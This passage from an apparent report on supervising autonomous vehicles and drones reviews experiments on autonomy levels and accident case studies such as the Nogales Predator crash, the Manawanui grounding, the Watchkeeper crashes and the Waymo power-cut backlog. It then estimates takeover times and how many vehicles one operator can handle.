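The average results for the convoy combine two groups that responded differently to autonomy level. Wright and colleagues tested how well participants could work out directions from an imagined position. Those with low scores found more targets with each increase in autonomy level. Those with high scores did best at the middle level, then dropped to about the same performance as the low scorers.

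The high scorers also had better situation awareness without RoboLeader, answering 84% of the questions correctly compared with 57% for the low scorers. With RoboLeader's help, the low scorers nearly caught up, since they improved and the high scorers did not. Frequent players of action games also did better on these questions at the manual and highest levels.

Wright and colleagues suggested that skilled operators disengage when they have too little to do, which would mean that no single autonomy level suits everyone. But each group had only 15 people, and the eye-tracking data only partly supported this explanation. Rebensky and colleagues excluded six participants whose trust ratings or number of photographs taken by hand were far from the average. These may have been the people who monitored the drones most unusually, so excluding them may have removed some of the variation between people.

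### Results from 2025 and 2026

Field evidence is still limited. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics*, a December 2025 study of delivery drones in upstate New York, covered 16 flights at a lower autonomy level and three at a higher one. Observers scored how well the pilots followed the flight path and altitude. Path scores were about 5% lower at the higher autonomy level, while altitude scores were uniformly high.

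Only two pilots flew all 19 flights. The researchers calculated that they had between a 19% and 61% chance of detecting a real difference in operator performance. The flights at the higher autonomy level also went beyond the pilot's sight, so any difference could have come from distance instead of autonomy.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, kept the autonomy level constant and changed the vehicle. Eighteen students and research staff watched a simulated autonomous car or drone and reported hazards as other vehicles approached. They rated their situation awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, so results from drivers may not apply to drone supervisors. But hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone and only eight positions around the car, so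 a drone in emptier airspace might be no harder to watch. In addition, self-ratings like these tend to reflect confidence as well as knowledge.

### A constant level and the moment of change

In the convoy and surveillance experiments, the autonomy level stayed the same throughout each mission. Their results therefore suggest that, just before a change, a supervisor is likely to be less busy and, at the highest autonomy levels, less likely to catch the machine's mistakes. Neither experiment measured what happens when RoboLeader stops planning routes halfway through a convoy, or when a drone that has been submitting answers without confirmation starts requiring it.

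The failure experiments come closer to testing a change in autonomy level. Endsley and Kiris's participants had to carry on alone after the expert system failed, and they were slower if their situation awareness was low. But this was a sudden, forced change to full manual control, unlike the partial changes that gave Sarter and Woods's pilots so much trouble. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied the reliability of an automated routine, but its task never changed.

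Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, observed that researchers had largely studied autonomy levels separately from changes of allocation over time. The change itself is likely to impair performance. Wright and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were slower and made more errors after switching between tasks. Preparing in advance reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. Wright and colleagues also suggest that a higher autonomy level can make the effects worse, because the operator has to find out what state the system is in before starting the new task.

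The convoy results give a rough idea of how much workload would rise if RoboLeader failed. People rated their workload at 47.5 with RoboLeader's full help and at 69.1 when they had worked without it from the start. After a failure, the workload would probably be higher than 69.1 for a while, because the participant would also have to catch up on the spacing and the route. A direct test would compare two groups working at the same autonomy level, one that had been there from the beginning and one that had just dropped to it from a higher level. Neither the convoy study nor the surveillance study included that comparison.

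## What do accidents show?

Few of the experiments described so far captured the moment when a system changes autonomy level. Accident investigators have to reconstruct that moment, so their reports describe it in more detail, though each covers only one case. The same five questions apply to each case: which autonomy level was in force, what changed it, what the operator believed, what the display showed, and what the operator's training had covered. Investigators seldom answer all five, and in the cases below they say least about the display.

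### Two consoles with the same levers

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the US border crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121* reproduces the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The pilot worked in a ground control station with two nearly identical consoles. Normally the pilot flies from the first and a Border Patrol agent runs the camera from the second, but either console can fly the aircraft. The function of each console's condition lever depends on what the console is controlling.

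| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, so the engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually leave the second console's lever in the middle, so the pilot has to move it forward to match the first console's lever before transferring control. That night, the autopilot was holding altitude, speed and heading when the first console locked up. The pilot, who later said he was in a "hurry", transferred control without using the checklist or moving the lever, and the engine stopped.

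The transfer changed what the lever did. The autonomy level stayed the same, because the same autopilot was still flying the aircraft under the same pilot. The T150 pilot who switched to a manual mode with the throttle low had much the same problem, because a lever position that had been harmless became a command.

The pilot saw that the drone was losing altitude but did not know why. A technician in the station recalled him saying that the second console had locked up too. They then began an actual transition to higher autonomy by switching off the ground transmitter so that the drone would start its lost-link procedure. In that procedure, it climbs to 15,000 feet by itself and flies a set course until contact returns.

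With its engine shut down, the drone could not climb. It sank below the transmitter's line of sight, so the pilot could no longer correct the lever. The drone had turned off its backup satellite link to save battery power, and the automatic engine restart needed the same equipment. The pilot's former instructor arrived shortly after the engine shutdown and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but it was too late to help. Handing a drone over to its automation is a sensible response to a confusing situation only if the automation still has what it needs to fly.

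A screen on the second console showed that the first had locked up, but the warning that the engine had stopped was apparently much weaker. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) called for adequate visual and audible signals, ranked by urgency, for engine failures and console lockups.

The pilot had little training for switching consoles. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match, and 27 hours on the Predator B. His records listed no specific training in switching consoles, and he had not completed the modules on handover procedures. US Customs and Border Protection, which operated the drone, had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the room, but the instructor was in another building. Yet a switch between consoles was easy to foresee, because the system had locked up nine times in three months,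 including twice before takeoff on this mission.

### A ship that was still on autopilot

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy's survey ship *Manawanui* ran aground on a reef in Samoa with 75 people on board, and it sank the next day. The accident is an unusually clear case of mode error, although the crew were on the ship rather than in a remote control room.

Rear Admiral Garin Golding, the head of the navy, explained in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* that the crew did not realise the ship was still on autopilot. They tried to change course with the thruster controls, which have no effect in that mode, according to gCaptain's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion*. When the ship did not respond, they concluded that the controls had failed.

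The ship kept heading for land. According to gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight*, it travelled about 635 metres and struck the reef several times before the crew disengaged the autopilot at 6:27 p.m. and regained control. The captain gave the order to abandon ship 19 minutes later.

In this case the autonomy level never changed, but the crew acted as if they had taken over. A pilot might make the same mistake with the survey drone by pushing the stick too slowly to leave Mission mode, and then wonder why it flies on. The ship's behaviour was the most obvious evidence the crew had, but it fitted both explanations, because the ship would not respond to the levers whether it was on autopilot or its thruster controls were broken.

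The Nogales pilot had made a similar wrong diagnosis. In both cases the equipment was working as it had been set to, and the operators blamed a fault. This was a reasonable guess at Nogales, where the consoles often locked up. But the response to a fault is usually slower or more drastic than the response to a wrong setting, which may take a second to correct. The navy's procedure for a suspected thruster failure requires the crew to check that the ship is under manual control, but this crew did not.

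The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists training, supervision, haste and distraction among 12 contributing factors. The court found deficiencies in the training and qualifications of key people on board. Golding added that the navy's ships have so little in common that sailors must adapt to new procedures whenever they change ships. The Nogales pilot had the same difficulty when he moved from one Predator to the other.

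### Overriding an automatic landing

The crew of the British Army's Watchkeeper, a reconnaissance drone, send commands from a ground station, and an onboard computer always moves the control surfaces, including during takeoff and landing. To intervene in a landing, the crew can abort it, cut the engine, or set the computer in advance to ignore certain problems. The third option played a part in two crashes, and the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains how this option works.

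During the descent, the computer checks for 20 conditions that can make it abort the landing, such as a poor position fix, a failed altimeter or too much speed. If it aborts, the drone climbs away and flies to a go-around point, and the crew see the reason and decide what to do next. Crews can override 12 of the 20 conditions one at a time. They can also select a master override, after which the drone will try to land regardless of the conditions unless the crew abort. The autonomy level stays high, but the system can no longer switch from landing to go-around on its own.

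The computer also has to detect when the drone has touched down. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reported that the manufacturer, Thales, had decided against a switch on the landing gear because rough landing strips would probably break it. Instead, the software checks for the typical motion of a touchdown, in which the ground pushes the drone upwards while its nose drops.

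The drone normally checks for this motion only within a metre of the ground. Once it has registered a landing, it sets the engine to idle and pushes the nose down to give the front wheel grip. With the master override selected, the drone raises the one-metre limit to 20 metres only if a laser altimeter fails late in the approach or the two altimeters disagree, in which case it stops using both. A sharp enough drop of the nose can then count as a touchdown by itself, even in the air, and the drone would idle its engine and push its nose down while up to 20 metres above the ground.

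The first drone, WK031, crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. According to FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed*, thunderstorms were forecast, and the crew worried that the laser altimeters would perform badly over a wet runway and cause a needless abort. They overrode the altimeter check and then selected the master override. The computer registered a landing while the drone was still in the air. The crew's display also showed a landing, so they did not realise the drone had crashed.

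The second, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down in southern England on 2 November 2015. The Register reported that the crew had selected the master override after two failed attempts to land, and that the drone hit the ground with its nose 35 degrees down.

Both crews had understandable reasons for using the override, and as far as they knew, it only stopped the drone from aborting the landing. It could also affect touchdown detection, depending on the altimeters, so the same command had different effects in different conditions. Sarter and Woods had found this pattern in airliners two decades earlier.

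The displays could also mislead crews. If a crew overrode a single condition and that condition then occurred, the display showed that the drone had aborted the landing when it was still landing. Two of the individual overrides were also swapped, and people in the programme knew about this fault.

The problem was known before the second crash. The military aviation regulator had issued safety advice in February 2015, and the inquiry was asked to find out how far people knew of it and applied it. But in a presentation the following month, Thales still recommended the master override where a go-around might put lives at risk. The company's recommendation has some logic, since a drone circling in bad weather can also kill someone, but it left the crew to weigh a visible danger against one that depended on details of the landing software.

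### Interrupting a go-around

A third Watchkeeper, WK050, crashed on 13 June 2018 after its software made the opposite mistake and failed to register a touchdown. The drone had landed too far along the runway at West Wales Airport. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* reports that it automatically aborted the landing near the end of the runway, went to full power and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided across a road and hit a tree close to a school, 900 metres beyond its intended landing point.

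Accounts differ on the crew's role. Forces News wrote that the drone would have completed its go-around if the crew had taken control. A press article, reposted in the forum thread *Pilot error brought down the Armies Watchkeeper*, quotes the official report as saying that the drone would have completed it if the crew had done nothing. The second version fits the system's design, since a Watchkeeper that aborts a landing goes around without a command from the crew.

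The change from landing to climbing was forced, and it was correct once the computer had failed to register the touchdown. It is less clear what the pilot believed. A drone that has just landed and then speeds up towards the end of the runway could easily look like a runaway, and cutting the engine might be the best way to stop a real one. In 2014 and 2015 the crews had prevented the computer from aborting the landing, while in 2018 the pilot stopped an abort that was working, so neither more trust in the automation nor less would have prevented all three crashes.

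Training could hardly have covered all of this. Janes reported that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence after two other Watchkeepers crashed in 2017. He said they had not fully understood how the drone worked, had used simulation too little, and had given crews too much complexity to deal with.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

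On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) mentions no change of autonomy level, though people often cite this case as a failure of autonomous weapons.

The Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, and the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the pilots. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired on the jet.

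Of the four functions that a designer can automate, the machine handled gathering and analysing the information, and the crew made the decision. In practice, the crew had little basis for deciding differently. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on recognising typical threats instead of false alarms. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

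The board also listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it meant the crew's isolation. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

Another account gives the machine a larger role. According to MIT Technology Review, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriots' operating protocol as "largely automatic". Both accounts can be true if the crews mostly approved the computer's results.

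On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq and killed its pilot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders then barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes. Such an order guarantees that a person makes the final decision, but it would not have saved the Tornado if the crew fired as the ministry described.

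### A boat under tow

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed US Navy vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel sped past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quoted a Navy spokesperson's preliminary explanation that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the vessel's engine. The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

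The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) also mentions software failures, human error and poor communication between the vessel's own systems and external autonomy software. But the only report it lists is DefenseScoop's article, which does not contain that explanation.

It is therefore unclear whether the command changed the control mode. An engine can start because the vessel has switched from standby to an autonomous mode, or because it has received a throttle command within the same mode. A clear mode display might have warned people nearby in the first case, but would have shown nothing unusual in the second. The accident shows that working next to a vessel that can still accept commands is dangerous, but it is not yet evidence about mode changes.

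### Cars: a takeover that never came and one that did

On 31 March 2026, the NTSB ruled on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads but requires them to keep watching the road. Skores described both crashes for CNN in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. On 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the stopped car's driver. On 3 March, another Mach-E hit stationary vehicles in Philadelphia, killing two people.

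In both crashes, neither the driver nor the system braked or tried to steer away. The first driver was probably looking at the navigation screen, and the second was intoxicated, speeding and using a phone. The NTSB named the drivers' overreliance on automation as a contributing factor, and found that the cars' monitoring systems did not detect glances away from the road.

In these crashes, unlike the others, the autonomy level stayed the same from the time the drivers stopped paying attention until the impact, so a clearer announcement of mode changes would have made no difference. The drivers should have taken over without a request from the car, but they did not.

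Ford replied that it "remains committed to safety" and would seriously consider the recommendations. It also pointed out that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That finding does not contradict the criticism, because a system that depends on an attentive driver can work as designed and still be dangerous if it does not detect when the driver is inattentive.

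On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman. Unlike in the BlueCruise crashes, the driver intervened. *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026) reported that the driver had overridden the car's self-driving mode, which matched local police findings.

Drivers can usually override such systems with the ordinary controls, including the accelerator. This lets them take over quickly in an emergency, but they can also take over unintentionally. The transition counts as voluntary because the driver started it, even if unknowingly. The findings are preliminary, and an override alone does not show what the driver intended.

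### How often do transitions go well?

Accident reports describe the transitions that ended badly and include very little about the rest. The account of the Nogales crash would be almost the same whether Predator pilots had forgotten the lever once in ten in-flight console switches or once in a thousand, though the error would be common in the first case and rare in the second.

The Nogales figures show how hard it is to choose between these. The drone was on its 118th flight, and investigators counted nine lockups in three months, at least two of them on the ground. Nobody published how many times a pilot had matched the levers and carried on. Forces News reported that five of a fleet of 54 Watchkeepers were lost up to 2019, but judging the master override would require knowing how many landings crews had made with and without it. For cars, the NTSB pointed out that no federal rule requires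 driver-assistance systems to record data during crashes, so even the failures are poorly documented.

A single accident can still show that a failure is possible. If an unmatched lever stops an engine and causes a crash, a designer can decide to fix the problem without knowing how often it happens. Rates matter more when a remedy has drawbacks. Banning the master override would prevent some crashes, but it might cause others if drones kept circling in a storm.

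The public record is also incomplete. When the Ministry of Defence (2019) released material on WK050, it withheld parts to protect the manufacturer's commercial interests and Britain's relations with its allies. The withheld parts included technical details of the system, which outsiders would often need to work out what the crew could have known.

### What "operator error" means after the event

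Soon after the Nogales crash, FlightGlobal reported that operator error had caused it, based on preliminary information from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's final ruling still began with the pilot's failure to use the checklist, but it also cited the instructor's absence, the unresolved lockups, and poor maintenance and oversight. Two of the NTSB's 17 recommendations to Customs and Border Protection called for pilot training. The first of the 17 was to change the system so that nobody could shut the engine down by accident.

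Whether investigators call an accident operator error depends partly on whether the operator broke a rule. The Nogales pilot skipped a checklist, so they had a clear error to name. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement when they killed two allied airmen, and the British board criticised the rules, the training and the computer's criteria. Yet the pilot and the crew had both acted under time pressure on a misleading picture of events. A designer who counts only broken rules would learn almost nothing about the Patriot accident.

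People can also judge the same software very differently. The inquiry into WK031 concluded that the flight computer had functioned "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, agreed with the findings but called the computer's logic "not fit for purpose", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. The inquiry's wording sounds like a mismatch between the design and what its users expected, while Garwood's holds the people who built and bought the software responsible.

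Hindsight has probably affected how people judge the WK050 pilot more than any other operator. We now know that the go-around would have worked, but at the time the pilot knew that the drone had landed long and was leaving the runway under power towards a road. Anyone who had followed the earlier crashes also had reason to doubt its landing software. If the go-around had failed and the drone had hit the school, investigators would surely have asked why nobody cut the engine.

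Investigators could test this by giving other trained crews the information the pilot had, second by second, and asking what they would do, without telling them the outcome. If most of them would also cut the engine, the cause probably lies in the design or the training. If hardly any would, the pilot's own decision explains more of the accident.

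## How long does a takeover need, and what if several vehicles ask at once?

The WK050 pilot had very little time to work out why the drone was climbing and whether to stop it. Psychologists have often measured how long a takeover takes, mostly with car drivers in simulators, and their results depend on which moment they count as the end of the takeover.

A driver is reading their phone while the car drives itself along a motorway at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). A broken-down vehicle blocks the lane ahead, and the car sounds a takeover request. The driver has to notice the sound, look up, see that the lane is blocked, and check whether the next one is free. They then decide whether to brake or change lanes, put down the phone, move their hands and feet to the controls, and act. Finally, they have to bring the car back to a steady speed and position. A survey pilot who takes over control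 of a drone goes through the same steps, using a camera picture and a map instead of the view through a windscreen.

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first action. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, measured it from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. By this measure, a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after two seconds does better than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes safely after three.

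### How quickly drivers act

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the averages differed from each other, not how much individual drivers did. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from these outliers. Conditions with a long average also tended to have a wide spread between drivers, so a change that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

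The table shows how much various conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long warning instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
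| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| A second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and traffic come from five or fewer studies each. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

The first row reflects the fact that drivers who have more time use more of it. The longest average in the data, 19.79 seconds, came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds with three-second warnings and 3.04 seconds with seven-second warnings. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how fast drivers can respond and partly on how fast they choose to, so designers can't treat 2.72 seconds as a fixed human limit when deciding how long a warning should be. Another review in the same paper found that longer warnings also led to better takeovers.

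Drivers in laboratory studies probably take over faster than drivers on an ordinary trip. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants usually know that a request is coming. In the simulator experiment of *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each person took over nine times and was told to drop their other task immediately, whereas someone who owns an automated car might go months without a request.

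*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers outside the laboratory, using data from four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These are no slower than the simulator results, but manufacturers often use trained test drivers who expect to step in.

### Steady control takes longer

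A driver's first reactions can be quick even if the driver has understood little. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes immediate reactions, such as looking up or switching the mode, from slower, deliberate ones. Drivers with better situation awareness had faster immediate reactions, but awareness added little to explaining how soon they deliberately took over. A system that records only when the driver switches the automation off could therefore give a poor idea of whether the driver was ready.

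Drivers can also take control before they fully understand the situation. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites eye-movement evidence that drivers need more time after taking control to see all the relevant objects around them. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the UK government's website, gives response times of 3 to 20 seconds in studies of how people regain awareness after a request.

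Steering takes longer still to settle. *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 30 metres a second, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Slightly unsteady steering may do no harm on an empty road, but the same driver would be poorly prepared for a second problem half a minute after the first.

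### What a seven-second warning buys

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* used a seven-second warning before a collision. A vehicle travelling at 30 metres a second covers 210 metres in that time.

If the next lane is full, the driver can only brake. On a dry road, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 metres to stop from this speed. That leaves 154 metres, or 5.1 seconds, before full braking has to begin, so a driver who acts after 2.72 seconds has 2.4 seconds to spare. On a wet road with half the grip, the car needs 113 metres to stop, so braking has to begin within about 3.2 seconds. The same driver then has only half a second to spare, and one holding a phone would probably hit the obstacle.

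This calculation assumes that the driver's first action is to brake fully in a straight line. Many drivers first brake lightly or turn the wheel while they are still working out what is ahead, and the car travels another 30 metres for each second they do this.

Reviewers have disagreed about how much warning is enough. Zhang and colleagues summarise one review that concluded that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate. Ten seconds would give the driver 300 metres, but the car's sensors would have to recognise the obstacle from that distance. They may not be able to detect a stationary car beyond a bend at all.

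### Remote operators and link delay

A remote operator may need more time to take over than a driver in the vehicle, particularly after doing something else. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) describes a study of remote drivers who could control an automated 40-tonne truck from a workstation over a 5G mobile link. When the truck needed help, a reading task slowed the drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds and delayed their decisions by 4.2 seconds.

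The 5.3-second delay in reacting is four times as long as the delay from holding a device in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, though the ratio means little because the tasks and measurements differed. A seven-second warning would clearly be too short for a remote driver who reacts this late. The delay also matters for staffing, because supervisors with several vehicles will often be busy with another one when a request arrives.

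The network link adds further delay. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes tests with a one-tenth-scale car over a 4G network. Signals took about 100 milliseconds to reach the car and 300 milliseconds to come back. Even an operator who reacted instantly would respond to an event at least 0.4 seconds late. A full-sized car at 30 metres a second would travel 12 metres in that time.

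A delay of 0.4 seconds adds little to the several seconds a human takes to react, but it makes the car harder to steer after the takeover. If the car drifts left, the operator steers right. The screen still shows the car on the left, so the operator steers further right and has overcorrected by the time the first correction appears. The car then swings back and forth, much as the process did under the inexperienced plant operators Bainbridge described.

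*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports a small experiment in which people operating a mobile robot first became measurably slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect at shorter delays. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports tests in which the network and the steering mechanism together delayed the vehicle's response by up to 750 milliseconds. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about four metres in 750 milliseconds.

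*Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator study of remote operation over a delayed link, was more encouraging. It judged its participants' performance "good enough" but called for studies in real traffic.

Comparable takeover times for ships and drones are harder to find. Wang and colleagues' participants reported hazards around a simulated drone but never had to take control of it. Lynch (2025) argues in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote ship operators will find decisions harder because they lack the physical cues they would have on board. A ship's officer may feel the engine change before any display shows it. Takeover time matters less for a drone that can hover, as long as its battery lasts.

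For road vehicles, the obvious response is to avoid urgent remote takeovers. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) cite the view that it would be unsafe to require a remote operator to take over a fast vehicle within seconds. They expect takeovers to be safe only if the vehicle is moving at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) or has already pulled over. They therefore prefer *remote assistance*, in which the operator chooses a route around the obstacle and the vehicle steers and brakes by itself. The operator's delay then lengthens the trip but does not make the steering unstable.

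### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

If vehicles need help only occasionally, it seems wasteful to give each one its own operator. The classic estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle uses two averages. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define *neglect time* as how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* as how long the operator needs to restore or maintain its performance. The maximum number of vehicles is the *fan-out*:

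fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a survey drone works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 90 seconds of help. While it works alone, the operator has time to help 13 others, so the fan-out is 14.

This assumes that the drones take turns needing attention, that the operator deals with one at a time, that a problem with one drone doesn't cause a problem with another, and that switching between drones takes no time. Crandall and colleagues concluded that neglect time and interaction time alone could not describe how such a team behaves. They added the time an operator spends choosing the next vehicle and understanding its situation, and the rule the operator uses to choose. If choosing a vehicle and understanding its situation takes 30 seconds per request, the fan-out falls from 14 to 11.

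Interaction time also depends on how the operator gives instructions. In Colley and colleagues' simulation, the operator guided automated cars through 600 metres of motorway road works. At the standard zoom, drawing the path with the mouse took at least ten inputs, placing points took seven, and choosing between paths the system offered took three. Participants resolved the fewest requests when they drew the path. They preferred choosing, although they were less satisfied with it.

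Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, report "limited success" in earlier efforts to increase the number of vehicles per operator, including a US programme that gave Predator operators several aircraft. Cook and Smallman also worried that the existing control stations already had difficulty supporting a single vehicle.

### Why requests form a queue

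Suppose an operator supervises ten vehicles, each of which requests help every 20 minutes on average, and each request takes 90 seconds. The operator is then busy for 15 of every 20 minutes, or 75% of the time. If requests arrive at random, some will still have to wait because they come too close together.

The simplest queueing model assumes random arrivals and handling times that follow an exponential distribution, in which most requests are short and a few are very long. The average wait is then:

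wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

For ten vehicles, this is 1.5 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 4.5 minutes. The operator attends to a quarter of the requests immediately, and the others wait six minutes on average. With 12 vehicles, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 13.5 minutes. The two extra vehicles triple the wait because they leave the operator so little idle time to catch up.

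However, the model assumes that requests arrive at a steady rate, no matter how many vehicles are already waiting. In a small fleet, requests slow down as the queue grows, because waiting vehicles don't make new ones. In a more realistic version, each vehicle runs for an average of 20 minutes after receiving help before it asks again. The table compares the two versions.

| Vehicles | Busy, steady stream | Average wait, steady stream | Busy, small fleet | Average wait, small fleet |
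|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 4.5 min | 65% | 1.7 min |
| 12 | 90% | 13.5 min | 75% | 2.5 min |
| 14 | Overloaded | Grows without limit | 84% | 3.6 min |

The simple model therefore overstates the waits for a small fleet, and by a lot near its limit. In the realistic version, when one operator has 14 vehicles, the number the fan-out formula allows, the average wait is less than four minutes. A drone hovering over a field can usually wait that long if it has enough battery, but a car stopped in a motorway lane cannot.

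### When the requests have the same cause

In both versions of the model, vehicles need help for unrelated reasons. But a power cut, a failed radio mast, interference with satellite positioning or a sudden storm can affect the whole fleet at once. If all ten vehicles request help at the same time, the first gets it immediately and the tenth waits about 13.5 minutes while the operator deals with the other nine. The average wait is nearly seven minutes, compared with 1.7 minutes on an ordinary day.

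The delays get worse if the cause of the requests persists. Suppose that during the power cut, each vehicle needs help again after five minutes instead of 20. The operator can still handle only one request every 90 seconds, so each vehicle gets help about once every 15 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other ten.

A larger operations centre with the same ratio of vehicles to operators does not shorten the wait when every vehicle asks for help at once. If 100 operators share 1,000 vehicles, there are still ten requests for each operator, and the last vehicles wait about as long as they would in a smaller centre. On ordinary days, unrelated requests average out so well that hardly any of them wait. After years of this, the company might reasonably conclude that it has too many operators, but it would have learned almost nothing about how long vehicles wait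 when they all ask at once.

Colley and colleagues tested how people cope with simultaneous requests in a small experiment. Their 23 participants received between one and four requests at the same moment and had two minutes to resolve them all. They could handle several at once, but their performance declined. The software allowed up to seven requests, but the researchers stopped at four because pilot participants had already found four very demanding. The simulation had no link delay, and the participants knew that requests were about to arrive.

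### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Fortune (2025) reported that it began with a substation fire and affected 130,000 homes and businesses. Videos on social media showed Waymo's driverless cars stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of intersections.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests a remote agent's confirmation that it is safe to go and waits for an answer. The agent doesn't drive the car. The arrangement resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if the person approves.

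This usually worked even during the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

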